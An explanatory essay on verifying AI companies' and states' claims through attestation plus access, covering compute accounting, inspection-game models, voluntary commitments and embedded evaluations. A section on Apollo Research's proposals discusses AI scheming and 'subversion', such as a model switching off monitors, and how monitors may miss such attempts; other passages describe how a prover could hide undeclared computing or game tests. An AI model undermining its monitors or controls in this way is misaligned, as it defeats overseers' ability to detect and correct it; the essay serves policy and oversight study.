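# Attestation-plus-access verification of AI activities: checking a party's claims by means of the access it grants

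## What it means to check a claim by being given access

Attestation-plus-access verification is a way to check whether a company or government is keeping a promise about AI. The party that made the promise states what it has been doing, precisely enough that the statement could be found false. It then gives an outsider enough access to its machines, records and staff to check the statement. Researchers have proposed the method for international AI agreements, under which rival states would check each other's computing work. Outside assessors already apply weaker forms of it to AI companies' safety claims.

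A company might promise not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification into computing hardware, describes how a developer could back up such a promise. The developer accounts for every job its data centres ran, showing that none contributed to a forbidden training run and that the operations add up to everything the machines could have done. In a simple version, a company officer signs a statement at the end of the year that no run went over the limit. An outsider then comes in, compares the job records with the machines, questions the engineers and reports the result to whoever relies on the promise. If the statement turns out to be false, the company loses something it values, such as a licence.

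*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the company in such a case the prover and the outsider the verifier, both terms from computer security. The prover can also be a state, which then answers for the private companies on its territory. The claim is what the prover states, and the access is whatever it lets the verifier see, use or question. The verifier's test produces a finding, which should have a consequence.

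If any of these parts is missing, the others lose much of their value. Without a prover who answers for the claim, nobody has both a duty to be accurate and the power to grant access. Without a claim, the verifier has a mass of computer logs and nothing to compare them with. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that even good data on hardware usage rarely settles what kind of work the hardware is doing, even when nobody is trying to hide it. Without access, the verifier has to take the claim on trust. Access without a test doesn't establish whether the claim is true, and is arguably worse than no access, because the company can afterwards say that outsiders had a look. The verifier also has to share its finding if others are to use it in their decisions.

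Someone other than the verifier usually imposes the consequences of a violation. Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate step from verification, and they find the same division in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states do with their nuclear material and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

Harack and colleagues write that verification serves to detect violations, to deter them, and to let a party that is keeping its word show this in an official and continuing way. The third purpose gives an honest prover, whether a company or a state, a reason to grant access, particularly if its rivals will hold back only when they can see that it is holding back too.

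### Counting computation

An AI model of the kind these agreements concern consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running huge amounts of text or other data through the model while a program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the outputs. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. They usually do a smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, before putting the model to use. Running the model, whether for customers or inside the company, is called inference. Training and inference both take place on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres.

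AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Most proposals for verification start from compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why. The most advanced models need enormous amounts of compute, which sits in large physical sites, and chips can't be copied like files. Compute is also measurable, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

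The unit of measurement is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed but in practice manages 40% of that. The training run then takes

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

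a little under a third of the limit in the example. A run of this size counts as "large-scale" for Baker and colleagues, who draw the line at thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. They leave smaller uses alone on purpose, since checking those would mean intruding on much more ordinary hardware and would take more precise methods.

A FLOP count is a stand-in for what people worry about. Baker and colleagues say that someone still has to work out whether a technical rule, such as a cap on operations, serves the purpose behind it. It may not, because better algorithms can get more capability out of the same amount of computation, and Harack and colleagues assume that they may do so quickly. Newer "reasoning" models also use more of their computation at inference, which a cap on training doesn't limit. So a verifier could confirm everything in the officer's statement while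 the company runs a model that the people who wrote the cap would have wanted to stop.

### A person's statement and a chip's message

The word attestation has two meanings in this field. In the first, a named and responsible person or body formally vouches for a claim, as when the officer signs a statement that no run exceeded the limit. The signature establishes who is accountable for the claim but adds no evidence about the computing. An officer who faces a penalty for a false statement does, however, have good reason to talk to the engineers before signing.

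Hardware attestation is a message, signed by a chip, stating which software the chip is running. *RFC 9334*, published in 2023 by the IETF, an internet standards body, describes the general scheme. A device produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. A bank's computer might refuse to transact with another system unless it knows that system is in a good state.

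The two differ in reach. A chip's message covers that chip, and it holds no information about ten thousand other chips in a building that nobody mentioned. The officer's statement can cover the whole company, but the officer can lie, or can simply not know. A verifier who has one kind of attestation therefore still has a use for the other. (The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses the word differently again: it defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, which makes the verifier the one who attests.)

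### Correctness and completeness

The officer's statement can be false in two ways. The company may have misdescribed a run it declared, for example by entering 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that took four times as much. Or every entry on the list may be accurate, but the list may leave out a run. A prover's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the prover should have declared.

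Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work between declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, the verifier has to establish that models and their outputs were produced as the prover says, and that the models have the properties the prover reports. For undeclared computing, it has to establish that the declared jobs account for all the use of the known data centres, and then that the prover has no hidden ones. A prover who wants to cheat will target the weakest of these checks, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check succeeds. If a verifier catches 95% of false entries but would find only one hidden data centre in ten, its overall chance of catching a cheating prover is about ten per cent.

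Completeness is usually the weak point. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, while a state that lacks the capability may need a great deal of evidence of different kinds to convince anyone. The IAEA Bulletin takes a similar view of nuclear material. It describes completeness as a problem that inspectors cannot effectively address without a high level of cooperation from the state, which leaves them dependent on the party that would be doing the hiding.

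Computing capacity is finite, which helps with verification. Say the company in the example owns 30,000 chips of the same kind. Over a year, again at 40% of full speed, they perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly four times the limit for a single run. If the company can account for 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the remaining 0.5 × 10²⁶ is too little for a forbidden run, even if the company secretly spent all of it on extending its largest declared run. But this conclusion depends on both the chip count and the 40% figure. At 50%, the same chips perform 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the unexplained part is big enough to hide a forbidden run.

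### Between trust and surveillance

In a trust-based regime, a company publishes its principles or reports on itself, and outsiders take its word without access to check it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that such principles are not binding and that outsiders often can't judge whether a developer lives up to them. They compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, law and institutions, and would be unlikely to board on the strength of the manufacturer's publicity alone. Self-reports are still useful because they supply claims that outsiders can test. It is harder to say when a promise alone is enough, and the answer depends on the stakes.

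At the other extreme is monitoring by satellite or by spying, which needs nobody's permission and is sometimes enough. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspection procedures because governments thought it impossible to hide a naval build-up. Data centres are different because an analyst with satellite pictures can find the building and make a fair guess at its power supply, but cannot tell which model is training inside, or for how long. Harack and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot reliably verify rules on AI by themselves, but want to keep them for catching sites that a state failed to declare.

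Checking by access lies between the two. It needs the prover's cooperation but not its good faith. Harack and colleagues design for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it and otherwise follows the procedure.

### Where the method comes from

Nuclear inspectors worked out much of this long before anyone applied it to AI. The IAEA was founded in 1957 (US Department of Energy, 2021). In 1972 its board approved the model for agreements under which states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. According to Rockwood's *IAEA Safeguards* (2022), the drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material a state had reported. In practice, though, inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites until Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme was discovered in 1991.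 In 1993 the IAEA set out to strengthen its checks that declarations were complete as well as correct. The IAEA still offers only "credible assurances", and its safeguards glossary says that absolute assurance is not possible. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework when they divided computing into declared and undeclared.

Financial auditors draw nearly the same distinction. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, sets its standard for audit evidence in *AS 1105*. Under that standard, managers who present their accounts as fair are making several assertions, some of them implicitly. One is that the assets exist and the recorded transactions took place. Another is completeness, which means that the accounts include everything they should.

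Brundage, Avin and colleagues brought this way of thinking to AI development in 2020 under the name "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can bear on. Many promises by AI developers are too vague to qualify. To use two of their examples, an outsider could examine whether a company follows the data protocols it has specified, but hardly whether it acts in line with "society's interests". They also borrowed safety engineering's demand for an explicit argument linking the evidence to the claim. In the computing example, the job records are the evidence, and they support the officer's statement only if accompanied by an argument that they cover every machine and that nobody has altered them.

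The most developed version for companies is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that independent auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and that each audit carry a grade for how much confidence it supports.

### What the method assumes

Even a cooperative prover doesn't guarantee that the check is worth anything. Four further things have to hold.

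1. The claim is testable. Keeping or breaking the promise has to leave evidence that could, at least in theory, reach the verifier. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements about intentions for this reason. Some claims about the models themselves are also out of reach for now: the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify, whereas the amount of computing and its division between training and inference are things an outsider could check today or soon.

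2. The access is real. Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues in 2026. When companies do let assessors see more, it is usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the company can have a large say in the timing, the scope and what comes out. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest prover might recognise when someone is testing a public product and fake the result.

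3. The verifier is competent and independent. Auditing an AI company takes expertise in testing models, in information security and in how companies govern themselves, and one organisation may not have all of it. It also takes people who can afford to displease the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and the industry.

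4. A failed check has consequences. Within a country a regulator or a court can supply them. Between states there is no such authority, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020, and a state that catches another cheating has to respond by itself, through sanctions, military action or building the forbidden weapon too. The last of these is a real deterrent, but a state that carries it out has also given up the restraint that the agreement was for.

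## When a promise is enough and when it needs checking

A check takes money and time, and it shows an outsider things the prover would rather keep private. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much the outsider learns and on whether the prover behaves better knowing a check is coming. A few invented numbers illustrate both.

### What a signed statement tells an outsider

Suppose 1,000 companies have promised to stay under the training limit, and 50 of them are secretly over it. At the end of the year, an officer of each company signs a statement that the company kept its promise. The 950 honest companies sign because the statement is true, and the other 50 sign because refusing would give them away. An outsider who has read all 1,000 statements still has to put the chance that any given company is cheating at 5%.

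Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the general version:

odds of a violation afterwards = odds before × (chance that a violator produces this evidence ÷ chance that an honest party does)

Here violators and honest companies are both certain to sign, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 19.

Now a verifier checks every company with a test that catches 90% of violators and raises a false alarm on 2% of honest companies. Five violators and 931 honest companies pass, so the chance that a company that passed is cheating is 5 in 936, or about 0.5%. If the test catches only 30% of violators, 35 of them pass, and the chance falls only to about 3.6%. The clean reports from the two tests might look the same, so anyone relying on one needs to know how good the test was.

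An alarm from the stronger test is serious but doesn't prove a violation. The test flags 45 violators and 19 honest companies, so a flagged company has about a 70% chance of being a violator. A verifier would want to check again before anyone revokes a licence.

A statement is better evidence if the signer risks punishment for lying. If officers face prison for a false signature, and half of those at the cheating companies therefore refuse to sign, then 25 of the 975 signed statements are false, or 2.6%, which is better than the weak test achieved. But the officers refuse only because they think somebody might discover the lie.

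All of this depends on the assumed 5% chance of a violation before any testing. Between rival states that suspect each other, that chance could be closer to 50%, and then even a clean result from the strong test leaves a 9% chance of a violation.

### When the risk of detection deters

So far the number of violators has been fixed. In practice a prover that expects a check may decide not to cheat. Let g be what it gains from a violation that nobody detects, L what it loses if the verifier catches it, and p the chance of that happening. If complying counts as zero, cheating brings on average

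(1 − p) × g − p × L,

which is negative when p is greater than g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 4, compliance pays once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state under an arms-control treaty.

The weak test's 30% detection rate is above that threshold. So even if an outsider learns little about a fixed group of companies from a check, the check can still keep most of them honest, provided they know about it and have something to lose. But a verifier who would find only one hidden data centre in ten would not deter this prover from building one.

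The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. A company that believes one secret training run would put it ahead of every rival might set g at 10, and with L still at 4, the chance of detection has to exceed 71%. If a company faces no consequences for failing a check, L is zero and no chance of detection is high enough to deter it from cheating. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes a similar point about outside testing of AI models in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), saying that testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as an obligation for companies to fix what testers find.

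False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest prover suffers a false alarm with probability a, and each one costs it F, Avenhaus's condition becomes

p > (g + a × F)/(g + L).

With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a loss of F = 1 per false alarm, the threshold rises only from 20% to 20.4%. If the test wrongly accused 40% of honest provers and F were 2, the threshold would rise to 36%.

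### Why inspectors keep their timetable secret

A verifier rarely has enough staff to check everything, and a prover can plan around whatever goes unchecked. Game theorists studied this problem during the Cold War. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) worked out how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes Dresher's game as one in which the inspected party can count the inspector's visits and commits at most one violation.

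In the smallest case, the verifier can make one visit in two years. If the year of the visit is fixed, the prover can safely cheat in the other. Suppose the verifier gains 1 by catching a violation and loses 1 by missing it, and the prover's gains and losses are the opposite. By von Stengel's formulas, the verifier should then visit in the first year with probability one third, and otherwise in the second. It favours the second year because an early visit leaves the prover free to cheat afterwards. The prover's best strategy is to cheat in the first year with probability one third. If it complied in the first year and the visit has been used, it cheats in the second. Over many repetitions, the prover complies throughout in four cases out of nine, gets away with a violation in four, and is caught in one.

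So the prover cheats more often than not, even though the verifier is playing as well as it can. Some cheating is normal in these models. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes the equilibrium of an inspection game as typically mixed, meaning that both sides choose partly at random.

Avenhaus uses ticket inspectors to explain why. If every passenger paid, the inspectors would collect no fines and the transport company would be wasting their wages. If the company dismissed the inspectors, passengers would stop paying. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who ride without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per check, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% of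 passengers ride without a ticket.

Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula for the share of checks. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A verifier who needs a visa and two weeks' notice to enter a data centre has a similar problem, because the operator knows in advance that an inspection is coming.

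In Avenhaus's arms-control model, full compliance is the equilibrium if inspections cost the inspector nothing, never raise false alarms and catch enough violations. Once false alarms can happen, the inspector gains nothing from checking an honest state and risks a false alarm, so it is tempted to skip the check, and the state is tempted to cheat. The remedy is for the inspector to commit credibly to a strategy in advance, announcing the probability of a visit but not the dates. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can do this may use the same random schedule as before, and that the other side then complies for as long as inspections remain. In the two-year example, the prover would still cheat after an early visit because no inspections would remain, which is a good reason never to let them run out. A treaty could supply the commitment by fixing the inspectors' budget and number of visits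 regardless of what they found the year before.

Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. This matters for the Bayes example, which treated the test's 90% rate of catching violators as fixed. A prover who knows the test will choose the violation it is least likely to catch, so the true rate may be much lower.

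Diplomats have often objected that such models assume bad faith in states that have ratified an agreement. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show compliance is a state's best course without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### How AI companies' voluntary promises have fared

AI companies have made many of their promises without an inspector to check them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading companies, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft and reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. They relied on what the companies themselves had published by the end of that year. Two of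 the researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which the market rewards anyway. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that followed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

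A zero means that the search found too little public evidence, so 53% is not the share of promises kept. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to discuss it. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies carried them out. Two years later, outsiders still could not tell whether a company had broken its commitments or kept them privately.

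At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Anyone can check whether a company has published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies had and six other signatories had not.

They then graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best provision any of its peers had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company's practice may be better or worse. xAI's practice was worse on at least one point, because it had committed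 to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

The frameworks' wording is a bigger problem for a verifier than their scores. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. Even with full access, a verifier could not establish whether a company had broken a promise to consider something.

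The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores conduct as well as documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks alone ran from B− to F. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models like its own. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

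One finding in the index depends less on the reviewers' opinions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, told Krishan (2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*) that Anthropic now says it will only consider such a pause if its competitors do the same, that OpenAI has attached similar conditions, and that Google DeepMind and Meta have voided their pledges.

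An inspector would not have helped here, because the companies changed their policies openly, and verification that can expose a broken promise still can't stop a company from withdrawing one. The new conditional pledges need checking more than the old ones did, because a company that will pause only if its rivals pause has to be able to see whether they have.

### The case for relying on trust

Promises without inspectors still have advantages. They can be put in place quickly. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and eight more in September, and they were to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal and work to one standard across countries with different laws. Nobody has to recruit and train inspectors. Checks also fall mostly on companies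 that have done nothing wrong. In the example, these made up 950 of the 1,000 companies under inspection, and 19 of them had to clear themselves of a false alarm.

Checking a promise can also expose secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to show its compliance may also make it less safe. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much deeper audits, accept that many details about AI safety and security are legitimately confidential. A full public account of how a company guards its model weights, for example, would help someone trying to steal them. For some promises, a leak during the check could do more damage than a violation.

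Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how much harm a violation would do. As a rough estimate, if 5% of companies are in violation and the strong test catches 90% of those in time to prevent the harm, a check prevents on average 4.5% of the harm a violation would do. If that harm is $10 million, the check saves $450,000, and a thorough audit could easily cost more. If it is $10 billion, the check saves $450 million. Deterrence adds to these savings, while false alarms and leaks reduce them.

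Someone who accepts a promise also rarely has to rely on trust alone, because the law can penalize companies that cause harm or break their word. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, so a court doesn't have to find out whether it kept its safety promises. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for applying this to AI, but warns that it might not work, could hold back open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A law can also penalize the broken promise itself, as California's SB 53 does by fining large developers that violate their own frameworks. Liability for harm is a good substitute for checking when a victim can trace the damage to a company that can afford to pay, but a poor one for a catastrophe,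 which could cost more than the company is worth.

Reputational pressure works faster than a lawsuit, but only against conduct the public hears about. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their standing affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He has an interest in saying so, though five of the nine companies answered the survey.

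Whistleblowers can tell it some of the rest. A large training run takes a lot of people, and if 100 of them know that it breaks the rules and each has a 0.3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. That would be enough to deter the prover with g = 1 and L = 4. The calculation assumes that the 100 people decide independently, which is doubtful when one employer can put the same clause in all their contracts. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's framework promises anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contract terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. An employee's report is also an unverified claim until somebody with access confirms it.

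### Which promises need a check

A promise alone is usually enough when the company would do what it promises anyway, as with reporting what its models can do. It may also be enough when outsiders would quickly notice a breach, as they did with the missing frameworks, or when the harm is modest and someone can pay for it. A promise to stay under a training limit meets none of these conditions, because breaking it could be very profitable, outsiders cannot see the training run, and compensation may be no use afterwards.

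Checking matters more between rivals. Harack and colleagues compare states without verification to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the other does. Two states may both want a limit on AI training and still refuse to sign one because neither can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of politically realistic agreements, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces.

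## Writing the claim and settling the access it needs

For a claim to be checkable, the company has to word it so that some possible observation would show it to be false. "We test our models thoroughly" doesn't meet this condition, because a company that ran one quick test could still say it, and a verifier with access to the whole building would find nothing to contradict it.

### From a promise to a claim

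A company that meant the promise seriously could sign something like this:

> In 2027 we put no model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP into use, inside or outside the company, until we had tested its final weights on the 2,000 dangerous requests in Annex A. No model we put into use complied with more than 20 of them. Urgent security fixes may go out before the test if we run it within seven days and list the case in Annex B. Signed: A. Jones, chief safety officer.

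This version has an object (every model over a certain size), a period (2027), a threshold (20 requests out of 2,000), a stated exception and a named signatory. The object matters because "our models" could have meant only the models on sale and left out a more powerful one used by the company's own engineers. Because the exception is in writing, the company can't later excuse just any untested release as an emergency, and a verifier can count the emergencies and ask whether they were real. The signatory should have authority over every release, since the head of one product team can't vouch for the other teams.

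A threshold needs a number of trials as well as a percentage. Suppose the limit is 1% but a model actually complies with 3% of dangerous requests. On a test of 50 requests, the limit allows no failures, yet the model would still pass about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). On a test of 2,000 requests, the limit allows 20 failures, and the model would comply with about 60 requests and almost never pass.

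Even a precise threshold is set on test performance, which may be a poor guide to danger. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Typical assumptions are that the developer has thought of all the serious ways the model could do harm, that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and that the testers got the model to show its full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers could not yet justify many of these well. In the example, the company would have to explain why its 2,000 requests cover the dangers that matter, and a verifier could dispute the explanation as well as the score.

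The signed statement then breaks up into smaller claims, and for each one the verifier can say what would refute it:

- The company's list of models is complete. A model over the size limit that runs on its servers but is missing from the list would refute this.
- The company tested the same weights that it put into use. A mismatch between the digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights would refute this.
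- It ran the whole test. The verifier would look for gaps in the logs, or for requests that somebody dropped from the annex after a bad result.
- Each model complied with at most 20 requests. A repeat of the test that gives 60 would refute this.
- Every case in Annex B was an urgent security fix. An email showing that a product team simply wanted to launch early would refute this.

The statement is true only if all five are. If a verifier is 95% sure of each one, and its possible mistakes are independent, it is only 77% sure of the whole.

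### Apollo Research's four claims

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, responded with *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

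The claims concern scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. People use that word for a range of things, so Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the object to subversion. A model commits subversion if it tries to undermine the methods its developer uses to shape its goals or keep it under control, or to do the same for its successors. In Apollo's view, a developer can safely go on building frontier models only if it can confidently make four claims:

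1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Separate claims make it easier to see which part of such an argument has failed.

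The claim about training is false if training rewarded a model for, say, switching off a monitor. Developers do much of their later training by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To refute the claim, a verifier would search those attempts and their scores for high-scoring subversion, because the finished model alone would not settle the question.

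A single test that provokes subversion counts against the claim about tests. But the developer can always object that the test was unrealistic, and if no test provokes subversion, a critic can always object that the tests weren't strong enough. They therefore need to agree on the tests, the number of attempts and what counts as subversion before anyone sees a result.

"Never attempted" sets the threshold for internal use at zero. One logged attempt refutes the claim, but no amount of sampling confirms it. Suppose the developer's staff held ten million sessions with the model, and the verifier reads 3,000 at random and finds no attempts. At 95% confidence, attempts could still have occurred in up to 0.1% of sessions, or 10,000 sessions. To do better, the verifier needs an automated monitor to scan all ten million, and the strength of that check depends on how many attempts the monitor misses.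 If it misses half of them, a single attempt has a 50% chance of raising no alarm. It therefore makes sense to test the claim about detection first, for instance by planting examples of subversive reasoning in the logs and counting how many the monitor catches.

Small changes of wording can alter what a verifier has to show. OpenAI adopted the four claims for a four-month pilot with Apollo, announced in November 2026, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's version. Subversive reasoning "would be detected" in Apollo's October text, but "would be detectable" in OpenAI's version and in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A developer whose monitors missed an attempt could still defend the later wording if a careful reader of the logs would have spotted the attempt. However, OpenAI's claim that tests "do not elicit subversion"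 is easier to refute than Apollo's inference about the model's tendencies, because a single counterexample is enough.

### Matching the access to the claim

Once the parties know what would refute a claim, they can work out what the verifier needs to see. For five common types of claim, this is the least access that could turn up a refutation:

| Type of claim | Example | Least access that could refute it |
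|---|---|---|
| Amount of computation | No training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP | Job records and chip counts for every site, and the right to compare them with the machines |
| Identity of a model | The company released the weights it tested | A fingerprint of the weights from the time of the test, and another from the weights now in use |
| Absence of a behaviour | The model doesn't disable monitors | Free questioning of the model, including a view of its written reasoning; logs as well if the claim covers past use |
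| Existence of a safeguard | A filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons | Test requests to the system that customers actually use, and a view of how the filter responds |
| Conduct of staff | No manager overruled a failed safety test | Private interviews with staff, and decision records to compare with their answers |

This minimum may leave the verifier with little confidence in a claim that survives. Someone who can only question a model might catch it disabling a monitor, but a hundred harmless conversations don't show that it never would. A verifier may also be restricted in what it can publish from interviews. In the OpenAI pilot, according to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

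Many evaluators want much more than the minimum, with good reason. A prover who draws up a fixed list of records knows what is in the records it leaves out, and a verifier who finds something odd in one log needs to follow it into others. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including one-to-one conversations with the relevant staff, with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms of the pilot much more restrictive.

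### Three levels of access to a model

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, developers should give external evaluators "appropriate" access. This can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but the Code doesn't specify what an evaluator should get. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) matched the three phrases to three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

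Types of access differ partly in how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and ends with a score for every possible next token. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numbers. White-box access gives a full view of them, as well as gradients, which measure how the result would change if those numbers changed slightly.

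| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, checkpoints, chain of thought, a version without safety training, the ability to switch off filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and scores, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters |
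| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training data, standing instructions and tools, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Non-public tool configurations, settings used when running the model, methods behind internal tests | Detailed breakdown of training data, design of the software around the model, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
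| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

AL1 is meant for minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk, and Charnock and colleagues regard it as the minimum under the Code. They call its information "minimal", though it includes the design of the safeguards, since evaluators are expected under the Code to judge whether these work. An AL1 evaluator has to take the company's word for the results of its internal tests. OpenAI once attested to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, but METR could not check this from the attestation alone.

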